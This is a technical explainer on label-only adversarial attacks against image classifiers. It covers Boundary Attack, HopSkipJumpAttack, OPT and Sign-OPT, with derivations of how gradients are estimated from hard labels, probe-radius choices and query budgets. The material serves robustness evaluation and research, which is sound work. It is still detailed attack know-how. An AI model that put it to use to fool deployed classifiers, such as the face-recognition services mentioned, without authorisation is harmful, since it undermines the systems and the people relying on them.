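# Gradient estimation from label-only feedback in decision-based adversarial attacks

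## What a label-only attack sees and what it tries to minimise

A decision-based adversarial attack, also called a hard-label or label-only attack, is a method for fooling a classifier using only the labels it outputs. An image classifier takes an image, represented as a list of d numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of a bagel that look identical to a person, but a classifier labels the second one "piano". An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific class that the attacker chose in advance.

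Two distances are standard for measuring how slight a change is. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity distance of 8/255 means that no value changed by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The l2 distance is harder to interpret because, for the same change per value, it grows with the size of the image. Dividing it by √d gives the root-mean-square change per value. An l2 distance of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in colour, d = 3,072) comes to about 2.3 brightness steps per value. On a 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528), the same distance comes to about a third of a step.

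Papers also report distance differently. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports the median l2 distance, while *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports the median of the squared l2 distance divided by the input dimension d. A CIFAR-10 distance of 0.5 in the first convention is about 0.00008 in the second.

### Three levels of access

Attacks differ most in what they can observe about the model under attack.

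- With full access ("white-box"), the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient, the direction in input space along which a score changes fastest.
- With score access, the attacker submits inputs and reads the scores. Nudging the input and watching a score move gives a numerical estimate of the gradient.
- With label access, the attacker submits inputs and reads only the winning class.

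*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, adds an intermediate level of access, where the model returns scores for only the top few classes. Its example of label-only access is a face-recognition tool that returns "match" or "mismatch".

Someone evaluating a defence usually has the whole model and could use its gradients. A label-only attack is still useful because some defences make the gradients useless without moving the adversarial examples any further from the original inputs, and an attack that doesn't use gradients is unaffected. *Defensive distillation* was one such defence. Brendel and colleagues found small adversarial changes on distilled networks where a simple gradient attack failed outright. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends at least one hard-label attack, and lists a white-box attack doing worse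 than a gradient-free one as strong evidence of hidden gradients. Label-only attacks also work on models without gradients, such as the boosted decision trees that Cheng, Le and colleagues attacked in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018).

An adversarial example at distance 0.5 shows that the smallest successful change is no larger than 0.5, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better attack or a larger query budget (the number of inputs the attacker may submit for one image) might have succeeded.

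### The margin function and the objective

Chen and colleagues write the attacker's problem in terms of a hidden score difference, the margin function S. For an original image x₀ with label y, and an altered image x:

- untargeted: S(x) = (highest score among the classes other than y) − (score of y)
- targeted at class t: S(x) = (score of t) − (highest score among the classes other than t)

The attack succeeds exactly when S(x) is positive. The set of points where S(x) = 0 is the decision boundary. A label-only attacker can't read S, but the label reveals its sign, which gives a yes-or-no answer φ(x): +1 if the attack succeeds at x and −1 if it doesn't. The problem is then

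minimise the distance between x and x₀, subject to φ(x) = +1.

Some papers fix the allowed distance in advance and count an attack as successful if it gets within that distance before the query budget runs out. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition with an l-infinity limit. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient-estimating attacks on deep networks are better at minimising the change, while gradient-free searches tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially an l-infinity one.

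Suppose a classifier gives an image the scores cat 0.70, dog 0.20 and fox 0.10. The untargeted margin is −0.50. A small change to the image moves the scores to 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09, and the margin rises to −0.47. An attacker who sees the scores can tell that the change was in a useful direction, but a label-only attacker can't, because the label is "cat" both times.

The basic difficulty is that φ is a step function of the input, flat everywhere except for a jump at the boundary. Cheng and colleagues point out that the usual numerical estimate of a gradient (evaluate at two nearby points, subtract, and divide by the distance between them) is zero on the flat part. They also point out that minimising a step function directly is a combinatorial search, which is close to hopeless in thousands of dimensions.

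How near does the attacker have to be before labels start to differ? Surprisingly near. Suppose the current point lies at distance h from the boundary, and the attacker submits probes, copies of that point shifted by a small distance δ in random directions. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so a typical probe moves only about δ/√d towards the boundary or away from it. Treating the boundary as locally flat, Chen and colleagues bound the chance that a probe lands on the other side by

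(2/c) · exp(−c²/2), where c is roughly √(d−2) · h/δ.

For a CIFAR-10 image with h equal to a tenth of δ, c is about 5.5 and the chance that a probe lands on the far side of the boundary is below one in ten million. A thousand probes would almost certainly all return the same label and give the attacker no information about direction. With h at a hundredth of δ, c falls to 0.55. The bound is then too loose to be useful, but a normal approximation puts about 29% of the probes on the far side. For a 224 by 224 image, even a hundredth of δ is too far, because the bound is about 3 in 10,000. So the attacker has to be almost exactly on the boundary before estimating its orientation.

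### Reaching the boundary by binary search

An attacker who already has one input that fools the classifier can reach the decision boundary in few queries. The classifier labels the original correctly and the other input incorrectly, so the boundary must cross the straight line between them. Each query at the midpoint halves the segment that contains the crossing.

Say the misclassified input lies at distance 8 from the original, and the line crosses the boundary at 2.9, which the attacker doesn't know.

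| Query | Distance tested | Classifier's answer | Crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | wrong | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | right | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 | wrong | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | right | 2.5 and 3 |
| 5 | 2.75 | right | 2.75 and 3 |
| 6 | 2.875 | right | 2.875 and 3 |

The attacker keeps the point at distance 3, which is the end of the last interval at which the attack still succeeds. Six queries have cut the change from 8 to 3, and ten more would shrink the remaining uncertainty a thousandfold. For l2 attacks, Chen and colleagues stop when the interval is d^(−3/2) of its original length, which takes 18 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 26 on a 224 by 224 one. They chose that threshold together with the probe radius δ so that h is at most about δ/√d, which is close enough for the probes to return different labels. For l-infinity attacks the search works the same way, except that the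 attacker clips each pixel's change to a shrinking limit instead of moving the point along a straight line.

Binary search finds a crossing, but it may not be the nearest one. If the classifier also errs in a thin pocket between distances 1.5 and 1.8 on the same line, none of the queries in the table land in it. *Sign-OPT* (2019) notes this problem in a footnote. Cheng and colleagues address it by moving outward from the original in small equal steps until the label first changes, then bisecting. This takes more queries and can still miss a pocket thinner than the step.

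Binary search to the boundary and gradient estimation at a boundary point both predate their use against neural networks. *SurFree* (2021) traces them to research on attacking protected images that goes back to 1997.

### Where the first misclassified input comes from

An untargeted attack can start from almost any image far enough from the original. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel at random and redraw until the classifier's label differs from the original label. Chen and colleagues blend the original with random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, either try 100 random directions and keep the one with the smallest distance, or attack a surrogate model (one the attacker owns) and start in the direction that attack produced.

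A classifier rarely assigns random noise to a chosen target class, so a targeted attack normally starts from a real image of that class. Such an image is always a valid starting point, but it may be a poor one. Chen and colleagues suspect that an arbitrary target image can trap the search in a bad local minimum, and they leave finding better starting points to future work.

The start becomes a real expense for attacks that restrict themselves to "sign directions", in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, either up or down. Such a direction keeps only whether each value should rise or fall to approach the target image, and throws away how far. It can therefore miss the target class altogether. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images per dataset, checking 200 distances along each direction:

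| Dataset | Direction from a target-class image reaches the target | Direction from an image of another class reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.7% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet | 10.1% | 0.5% |

On ImageNet, nine out of ten of these informed guesses fail, so an attack of this type can use up much of a small query budget before it has anything to refine.

### Boundary Attack

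Brendel and colleagues introduced Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks and natural images at the scale of ImageNet. It starts from a misclassified input far from the original and works inward, in rounds:

1. Draw a random perturbation and adjust it so that the new point stays at the same distance from the original as the current one. This is a sideways step on a sphere around the original.
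2. Submit the new point. If the attack no longer succeeds there, discard it and draw again.
3. If it does succeed, take a small step straight towards the original and submit that point too.
4. If the attack still succeeds, make this the current point. Otherwise stay put.

The attack adjusts the sizes of its sideways and inward steps according to how often each succeeds. Near a locally flat boundary, about half the sideways steps should stay on the successful side. If well under half do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attack shortens them. If half or more do, it lengthens them. The inward step shrinks when too many inward moves fail and grows when most succeed. As the point nears the original, the inward step must keep shrinking to make progress, and the attack has converged when the step size reaches zero.

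The results were good, which is somewhat surprising for such a simple procedure. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the median squared distance per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for two white-box attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and DeepFool respectively. Ten runs on one image ended in essentially two solutions at similar distances, so the random start seems to matter little, at least in the untargeted case.

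Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries (forward passes) to ResNet-50 per image, averaged over 20 images. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, which compute gradients, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Boundary Attack's figure is for full convergence, and it takes far fewer queries to find a change too small for a person to notice. Even so, 1.2 million queries per image is impractical against most online services and burdensome for an evaluator with a thousand test images.

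*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the inefficiency to blind search. Each proposal is a fresh random draw, and Boundary Attack carries over only its current position and the two step sizes. The 50% rule tunes the sideways steps so that about half of them fail, which is close to the even split at which a yes-or-no answer carries the most information. But the attack discards every failure, even though a failed step shows that the boundary lies between the current point and that particular neighbour.

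Brendel and colleagues suggested improving this by using the recent history of successful and unsuccessful proposals to shape the next one. Chen and colleagues went further with HopSkipJumpAttack, which uses both successes and failures to estimate the boundary's orientation.

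## Estimating the boundary normal by counting labels

HopSkipJumpAttack uses labels to estimate the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary at the current point. The normal is also the direction of the gradient of the margin function S, because S is zero along the boundary and changes only when a point moves off it. A step along the normal is the shortest route into the region where the attack succeeds, and it leaves room to move closer to the original image afterwards.

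Chen and colleagues estimate the normal in four steps:

1. Find a point x on the boundary by binary search.
2. Draw q random directions u₁, …, u_q, each of length 1, with every direction equally likely.
3. Submit the probes x + δu₁, …, x + δu_q and read their labels. The distance δ is the probe radius.
4. Multiply each direction by +1 if the attack succeeded at that probe and by −1 if it failed, then take the average.

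In symbols:

estimate = (1/q) · [φ(x + δu₁)·u₁ + … + φ(x + δu_q)·u_q]

A failed probe counts as much as a successful one, because it is evidence that the normal points away from that probe's direction. Only the direction of the average matters. For l2 attacks, Chen and colleagues rescale the average to length 1, and for l-infinity attacks they keep only the sign of each entry. The attack then steps in that direction, returns to the boundary by binary search and estimates the normal again. It uses 100√t probes in round t, so later estimates are more accurate.

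No probe depends on the answer to another, so an attacker can submit all q in one batch. Boundary Attack must wait for each answer before choosing its next step, which makes it slower even at the same number of queries. The qFool attack in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) uses the same signed average. *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (2023) builds on the HopSkipJumpAttack loop and estimator.

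### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, the boundary is a straight line through the current point, and the normal is (0.6, 0.8). The attacker doesn't know the normal and sends four probes.

| Probe direction | Attack succeeds? | Direction times label | Part along the normal | Part along the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
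| (−0.6, 0.8) | yes | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | −0.96 |
| (0, −1) | no | (0, 1) | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | no | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Sum | | (1.2, 2.4) | 2.64 | −0.48 |

Rescaled to length 1, the sum is (0.45, 0.89). That is about 10 degrees away from the true normal.

The attacker sees only the first three columns, but the last two explain the result. Multiplying by the label makes every component along the normal positive, so those components add up, while the components along the boundary have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

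### Why the average points along the normal

The same argument works in any number of dimensions if the boundary is flat. Let n be the normal, with length 1. Split each probe direction into two parts, u = βn + s, where β is the cosine of the angle between u and n, and s lies along the boundary. Moving along a flat boundary never crosses it, so the label depends only on β: the attack succeeds if β is positive and fails if β is negative. The direction times its label is therefore

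sign(β)·u = |β|·n + sign(β)·s.

The directions βn + s and βn − s are equally likely and have the same label, so the sideways parts cancel on average. This leaves n times the average of |β|, which points exactly along the normal.

In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) derive the same estimator differently. They draw probes from a round Gaussian cloud centred on the boundary point. The boundary cuts the cloud in half, and the mean of the successful half lies along the normal n. Because the cloud is symmetric, flipping the signs of the failed probes turns them into further samples from the successful half. If the attacker stretches the cloud so that its covariance matrix is Σ, the mean lies along Σn instead of n.

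The sideways parts of the probes cancel only on average. Each probe adds a length |β| in the right direction and a random sideways part of length nearly 1. In d dimensions the average of |β| is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.014 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

### How accurate the estimate is

The usual measure of accuracy is the cosine similarity γ, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. Ma and colleagues derived its expected size for probe directions that are perpendicular to one another. Their proof is for a version of *Sign-OPT*, which probes differently, but it uses only the fact that each label gives the sign of a slope, so it also applies here as long as the boundary is flat at the scale of the probes.

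The derivation is short. The signed sum of q perpendicular unit vectors has length √q, and its part along the normal is |β₁| + … + |β_q|. So

γ = (|β₁| + … + |β_q|) / √q.

Squaring the bracket gives q terms of the form βᵢ², each with mean 1/d, and q(q−1) cross terms |βᵢ||βⱼ|, each with mean 2/(πd). Dividing by q gives

E[γ²] = (1/d) · (2(q−1)/π + 1).

An attacker who could measure each slope exactly would weight each direction by βᵢ instead of by its sign, and would get E[γ²] = q/d. This is the best possible result for the same q directions, because the weighted sum is the projection of the gradient onto the space they span. For large q, the label-only estimate achieves 2/π, or about 0.64, of this value. Seeing one bit per probe instead of a real number therefore lowers the squared cosine by about 36%, and the cosine itself by about 20%. About 57% more probes make up the difference.

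That is a surprisingly small price. Dimension matters far more, as the typical (root-mean-square) cosines show:

| Probes q | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-10, exact slopes | 224 by 224, labels | 224 by 224, exact slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.046 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.065 | 0.082 |

With 200 probes, the estimate is about 78 degrees from the true normal on a CIFAR-10 image and about 88 degrees on the larger one. The larger image has 49 times as many values, so matching the CIFAR-10 accuracy takes 49 times as many probes, or about 9,800. Access to scores would not remove this problem, since the values in the exact-slope columns fall just as fast.

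HopSkipJumpAttack draws its directions independently, so they are only nearly perpendicular, but this makes little difference while q is much smaller than d. Rahmati and colleagues prove an error bound for independent Gaussian probes that leads to the same figure. The expected average has length about 0.80, and the main term of the bound on the random error is √(d/q). For 200 probes on a CIFAR-10 image, that term is 3.9, so the expected average is about a fifth as long as the random error.

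An estimate this poor is still useful because it is much better than a random guess, and the attack needs only a few such estimates to make progress. A random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√d, or 0.018 on CIFAR-10, so 200 probes improve on it about elevenfold. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries allow about five rounds of HopSkipJumpAttack, with predicted cosines between 0.14 and 0.22. Chen and colleagues report a median l2 distance of 0.56 on a ResNet after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack.

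### The link to one-bit compressed sensing

The formula takes a plain average of the signed directions. A better calculation could in principle produce a more accurate estimate from the same labels. There is theory on this question in one-bit compressed sensing, the problem of recovering an unknown vector from the signs of its inner products with many known directions. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) treats the gradient as the unknown vector, in a setting where an optimiser can only find out which of two points has the larger function value. Labels at the boundary fit this setting because S is zero at the current point, so the label of a probe shows whether S is larger or smaller there.

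Their estimator looks for the vector g that agrees best with the answers:

maximise y₁(u₁·g) + … + y_q(u_q·g), subject to ‖g‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖g‖₁ ≤ √s,

where yᵢ is the +1 or −1 answer for probe i, ‖g‖₂ is the ordinary length of g, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Without the second constraint, the solution is the signed sum rescaled to length 1, which is the HopSkipJumpAttack estimate. So the signed average is already the best fit by this criterion for an attacker who assumes nothing about the gradient.

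The second constraint reflects an assumption that the gradient is compressible, meaning that a small share of its entries accounts for most of its length. A gradient with only s nonzero entries satisfies this assumption. Cai and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the number of probes needed for a given accuracy grows as s·log(2d/s) instead of in proportion to d. For s = 50, going from a CIFAR-10 image to a 224 by 224 image would then multiply the number of probes needed by 1.8 instead of 49.

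This helps against an image classifier only if the classifier's gradient is compressible. If the entries vary in size like draws from a bell curve, the smallest s that satisfies the constraint is about 0.64d, or nearly 2,000 on CIFAR-10, and the saving disappears. The guarantee also requires many probes when the attacker wants high accuracy, because their number grows with the inverse fourth power of the allowed error. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without extra structure, the worst-case number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to d. They also note that one-bit answers can reveal only the gradient's direction, never its length.

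### Curvature

Real boundaries bend, so a probe can land on the wrong side of where a flat boundary would put it. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues bounds the resulting error at a point exactly on the boundary. It assumes that the gradient of S changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where ‖∇S‖ is the length of the gradient. As δ shrinks to zero the cosine goes to 1.

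The proof goes as follows. Moving from x to a probe changes S by δ‖∇S‖β, plus a curvature term no larger than Lδ²/2. Curvature can therefore flip the label only if |β| is smaller than w = Lδ/(2‖∇S‖). This divides the sphere of probe directions into three regions:

- a cap around the normal, where β > w and the label is always +1
- an opposite cap, where β < −w and the label is always −1
- a band around the equator, where |β| < w and the label could be either

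The average over the two caps points exactly along the normal, by the same symmetry as before. The proof makes no assumption about the labels in the band. If p is the chance that a probe falls there, the band shifts the expected estimate by at most 3p. The part of the estimate that points along the normal has length E|β|, so the cosine is at least 1 − ½(3p/E|β|)².

High dimension hurts the estimate in two ways. Random directions concentrate near the equator, so the share of probes in a band of fixed width grows as √d, and the useful signal E|β| shrinks as 1/√d. The ratio p/E|β| is therefore about wd, and substituting it gives the d² in the theorem. The theorem guarantees a cosine of 0.9 for the expected estimate on a CIFAR-10 image only if the gradient changes by no more than about one part in 10,000 over the probe radius.

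This is a worst-case bound, and typical curvature probably causes much less error. Suppose the boundary bends like a bowl, rising equally in any two opposite sideways directions. Then βn + s and βn − s still get the same label, the sideways parts still cancel, and the expected direction is exactly right. The bend mainly adds noise, by making one label more common than the other. Rahmati and colleagues also rely on earlier findings that the boundaries of deep networks have low mean curvature near data points. If the attacked model's boundary does too, a radius well above the theorem's limit may work.

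### Points slightly off the boundary

Binary search stops close to the boundary but never exactly on it, on the side where the attack succeeds. What matters, as before, is how the leftover distance h compares with δ/√d, the typical movement of a probe along the normal:

c ≈ √d · h/δ.

When c is well above 1, nearly all probes return the same label.

*Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* repeats a warning from Chen and colleagues that the estimate is accurate only on the boundary. If the boundary is flat, estimating away from it adds noise but no bias in direction. The sideways components still cancel in expectation, so the expected estimate points along the normal, but its length shrinks by a factor of exp(−c²/2) while the random sideways components don't shrink.

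Chen and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, the mean label φ̄ over all q probes:

estimate = (1/(q−1)) · [(φ₁ − φ̄)·u₁ + … + (φ_q − φ̄)·u_q]

Suppose 90 of 100 probes succeed and 10 fail. The mean label is 0.8, so each success now gets a weight of +0.2 and each failure a weight of −1.8, and the 90 successes together weigh as much as the 10 failures. The estimate now points from the average failed probe towards the average successful one. Before the subtraction, it was mostly the average of 90 directions whose only common feature was that they didn't cross the boundary. If all the labels agree, every weight is zero and the attacker has no estimate.

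For a flat boundary and q much smaller than d, a normal approximation gives the share of the on-boundary accuracy that survives:

| c | Probes on the far side | Cosine kept without baseline | Cosine kept with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 88% | 96% |
| 1 | 16% | 61% | 83% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 14% | 45% |

The baseline requires no queries and more than triples the cosine at c = 2. It can't help when the point is much further from the boundary, since at c = 3 fewer than one of 200 probes would land on the far side on average.

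Chen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the baseline reduces the variance of the estimate, summed over all d entries, whenever the mean label is at least of the order of 1/√q in size. With 100 probes, the condition in their proof requires a split more uneven than about 60 to 40. The theorem's formula for the size of the reduction is inconsistent with the proof, because a failure is labeled 0 in the proof but −1 in the statement. This mismatch inflates the main term of the printed reduction fourfold, and for a mean label of 0.8 the formula would cut the variance by more than 100%. With labels of +1 and −1, the variance falls to about 1 − φ̄² of its former value. In the 90-to-10 example that is 0.36, which matches the fall in the sum of the squared weights from 100 to 36.

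### Choosing the probe radius and the search tolerance

The probe radius must be small to limit the error from curvature, but large enough to offset the leftover distance h. Chen and colleagues tighten the binary search, which takes few queries and reduces h, so they can use a smaller radius.

Let D be the distance from the original image to the point where the search starts, and let θ be the fraction of that interval at which the search stops. The leftover distance h is then at most θD, and c is at most about √d·θD/δ. Setting δ = √d·θD caps c at about 1 in any dimension. Theorem 2 requires δ to shrink in proportion to 1/d. Both conditions hold if

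θ = d^(−3/2) and δ = D/d.

For l-infinity attacks the tolerance has to be d^(−2), because an equal leftover gap in every value adds up to an l2 distance √d times as large. A search then takes 24 queries instead of 18 on a CIFAR-10 image, and 35 instead of 26 on a 224 by 224 image. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of d, so it stays small compared with the hundred or more probes in each round.

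A cap of 1 on c is somewhat loose. In the worst case, c = 1, the cosine is 17% lower even with the baseline, although most searches end closer to the boundary. More queries would lower the cap, but numerical precision limits how far. With D = 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the final search interval corresponds to a change of about 10⁻⁷ per value, and neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1 are already 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart.

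The probes are also tiny. With D = 1, a typical probe on a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.0015 of a brightness step, so an online service that rounds its inputs to whole brightness steps would erase it. On a 224 by 224 image, the change is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per value, smaller than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers above 0.25. Evaluators who use the formula on large images should check that the probes survive rounding.

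Liu and colleagues rescale the radius after each round according to how far the share of successful probes was from one half, instead of computing it from a formula. This requires no assumptions about D or θ. However, the attacker can't tell from an uneven split alone whether to increase or decrease the radius. It should increase if the point is too far from the boundary, and decrease if the boundary curves too much within the radius.

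### Testing the radius and the baseline

In Appendix B of their paper, Chen and colleagues test both choices on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They run the l2 attack on randomly sampled images and estimate the gradient direction at rounds 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Because they have the model, they can compute the true gradient and measure its cosine similarity to the estimate. They try probe radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times their proposed value, each with and without the baseline.

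The proposed radius gives the highest cosine on average. The baseline improves the estimate further, and it helps most at badly chosen radii, where the labels split unevenly. Both results fit the theory.

The appendix defines the proposed radius as 10√d·θD, which is ten times the main-text value, D/d. The main-text radius is therefore the setting that the appendix calls 0.1 times the proposed value, and it did worse on average. The bound on c probably explains why. At the main-text radius, c can be as large as 1. At the appendix's proposed radius, which did best in the test, c is at most 0.1, so being slightly off the boundary has almost no effect on the estimate. At the smallest radius tested, c can reach 10, and for most points all the labels would then agree. At radii above the best one, c is negligible, and the drop in accuracy presumably comes from curvature.

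The radii were tested in coarse steps of ten, so the best radius for this network could be somewhat above or below the one that performed best. The test also covers only one undefended network on small images, and a model whose boundary has a different curvature could have a different best radius. Anyone who implements the attack from the main-text formula starts with a radius that was outperformed even in this test.

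## Estimating how the distance along a ray changes

HopSkipJumpAttack moves a point along the decision boundary. An attack called OPT, by Cheng and colleagues, searches for a direction instead. A direction θ defines a ray from the original image x₀, and the ray distance g(θ) is how far along it the attacker has to go before the attack succeeds:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the attack succeeds at x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖.

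From here on, θ, which denoted the search tolerance in the previous section, denotes a direction. The attacker minimises g over all directions, and the adversarial example is the point where the ray in the minimising direction meets the boundary.

The label is a step function of the input, but the distance g is a real number that usually changes only slightly when the ray turns slightly. Cheng and colleagues show this in two dimensions for boosted decision trees, where g is continuous even though the classifier's output jumps. An attacker can therefore minimise g with standard methods that need only function values.

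Trying directions at random is not enough. On CIFAR-10, 300,000 random directions brought only 10% of the images within an l2 distance of 0.15. OPT reached an average distance of 0.163 after about 77,000 queries, while Boundary Attack needed about 124,000 to reach 0.158.

### Slopes from finite differences

OPT estimates the gradient of g by turning the ray slightly and measuring the distance again. For a random direction u and a small number ε, the estimate is

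[(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) / ε] · u.

The fraction is the slope of g in direction u, so directions in which g changes quickly get more weight. A single direction gives a very noisy estimate, so Cheng and colleagues average over 20. They set ε to 0.005 and choose each step size by a line search, which tries several sizes and compares the resulting distances.

Labels don't reveal g directly, so every value costs a binary search. Since a slight turn changes g very little, OPT starts from the old distance:

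1. Query the new ray at the old distance.
2. If the attack fails there, move outward in steps of 1% until it succeeds. If it succeeds, move inward in steps of 1% until it fails.
3. Halve the interval between the last two points until it is short enough.

To see how short the bracket must be, suppose θ and u both have length 1 and the ray meets the boundary at 45 degrees. On a CIFAR-10 image, a turn of 0.005 in a random direction then typically changes g by about 9 parts in 100,000. Two queries bracket the new distance to within 1%, and 13 halvings narrow the bracket to about one part in a million. The slope estimate therefore takes 15 queries and has an error of roughly 1%.

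Each search takes more queries as the attack approaches a minimum, because the gradient of g gets smaller. The convergence theorem of Cheng and colleagues requires the error in g to shrink in proportion to ε and to the square of the gradient length that the attacker wants to reach, and ε has to shrink too. Halving that length therefore adds about three queries to every search.

The lengths of θ and u matter when implementing the formula. A Gaussian random vector has length about √d. If θ has length 1 and u is left unscaled, a setting of 0.005 therefore turns the ray by 15 degrees on a CIFAR-10 image and by 63 degrees on a 224 by 224 image. If θ and u have equal lengths, the same setting turns it by at most 0.3 degrees.

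### One query for the sign of a slope

*Sign-OPT* keeps the ray distance as the objective but measures only whether it rises or falls. That takes one query, at the old distance along the new ray:

x₀ + g(θ) · (θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖.

If the attack succeeds at the old distance along the new ray, the ray has already reached the adversarial region, so g has not risen. If it fails, the boundary normally lies further out, so g has risen. The second inference is wrong if the new ray passes through a thin adversarial pocket closer in, but this should be rare for a very small turn.

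A two-dimensional example shows both measurements. Let the original image be the point (0, 0), and let the attack succeed wherever 0.6a + 0.8b is greater than 3. The ray (1, 0) meets the boundary at distance 5. Turning the ray to (1, 0.01) shortens the distance to 4.934, so a finite difference gives a slope of about −6.55. A single query at distance 5 on the new ray succeeds, so the attacker learns that the slope is negative but not how steep it is.

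OPT already makes this query as step 1 of the search above. Sign-OPT skips the other 14 queries, which only measure the size of the change.

With q directions, the gradient estimate is

(1/q) · [s₁u₁ + … + s_q u_q],

where sᵢ is +1 if g rose in direction uᵢ and −1 if it fell. The attacker moves θ against this vector, runs one binary search to find the new g(θ), and repeats. The experiments in *Sign-OPT* use 200 directions per estimate. Fewer directions made each estimate noisier and slowed the attack, but the number had no visible effect on the distance it finally reached.

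### Does the sign trick sacrifice accuracy?

At 15 queries per value of g, 200 finite differences take about 3,000 queries, while 200 signs take 200. But Ma and colleagues write that Sign-OPT "significantly sacrifices gradient accuracy", and Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say much the same in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*.

For a fixed set of directions, the loss is modest, about 20% of the cosine similarity according to the accuracy formula in the previous section.

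For a fixed number of queries, signs are far more accurate:

| Queries | CIFAR-10, finite differences | CIFAR-10, signs | 224 by 224, finite differences | 224 by 224, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.11 |

These cosines assume perpendicular directions. With 3,000 independent random directions on CIFAR-10, the 0.79 would fall to about 0.62. Either way, finite differences along random directions are worthwhile only if computing a value of g takes fewer than π/2, or about 1.6, queries. The common statement is therefore correct for a fixed number of directions but wrong for a fixed number of queries, which is the relevant comparison under a query budget. It is more persuasive for a direction taken from a surrogate model, where the size of the slope shows how good the guess is. Ma and colleagues' Prior-OPT attack measures the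 full value of those slopes.

The same arithmetic predicts that Sign-OPT should need about 9.5 times fewer queries than OPT for the same accuracy. *Sign-OPT* reports a saving of 5 to 10 times. Its results for untargeted l2 attacks, on 100 images per dataset, include these average distances, with success rates at thresholds of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Queries | OPT | Sign-OPT |
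|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 0.77 (37%) | 0.26 (73%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.33 (61%) | 0.13 (95%) |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 16.77 (14%) | 2.99 (50%) |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 4.27 (34%) | 1.21 (90%) |

Sign-OPT finds closer adversarial examples with 4,000 queries than OPT does with 12,000, and closer ones with 30,000 than OPT does with 160,000. The sign trick may not explain all of this gap, because OPT as published averages 20 directions and Sign-OPT averages 200. A cleaner test in the same paper runs another optimiser, ZO-SignSGD, on g with and without the one-query sign. The one-query version needed clearly fewer queries. Sign-OPT still did better than that version, which the paper attributes to Sign-OPT keeping the size of each direction's entries, while ZO-SignSGD reduces every entry to +1 or −1.

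### SVM-OPT

*Sign-OPT* also tests a variant that asks more of the same answers. SVM-OPT looks for a vector z that agrees with every observed sign, and among those it picks the shortest one that does so with some margin:

minimise ‖z‖², subject to sᵢ(z·uᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the calculation behind a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points. The constraint printed in the paper is z·uᵢ ≥ sᵢ, which looks like a slip. It would let z have any positive slope in a direction where g fell, and if the directions were perpendicular to each other, the solution would ignore all those where g fell.

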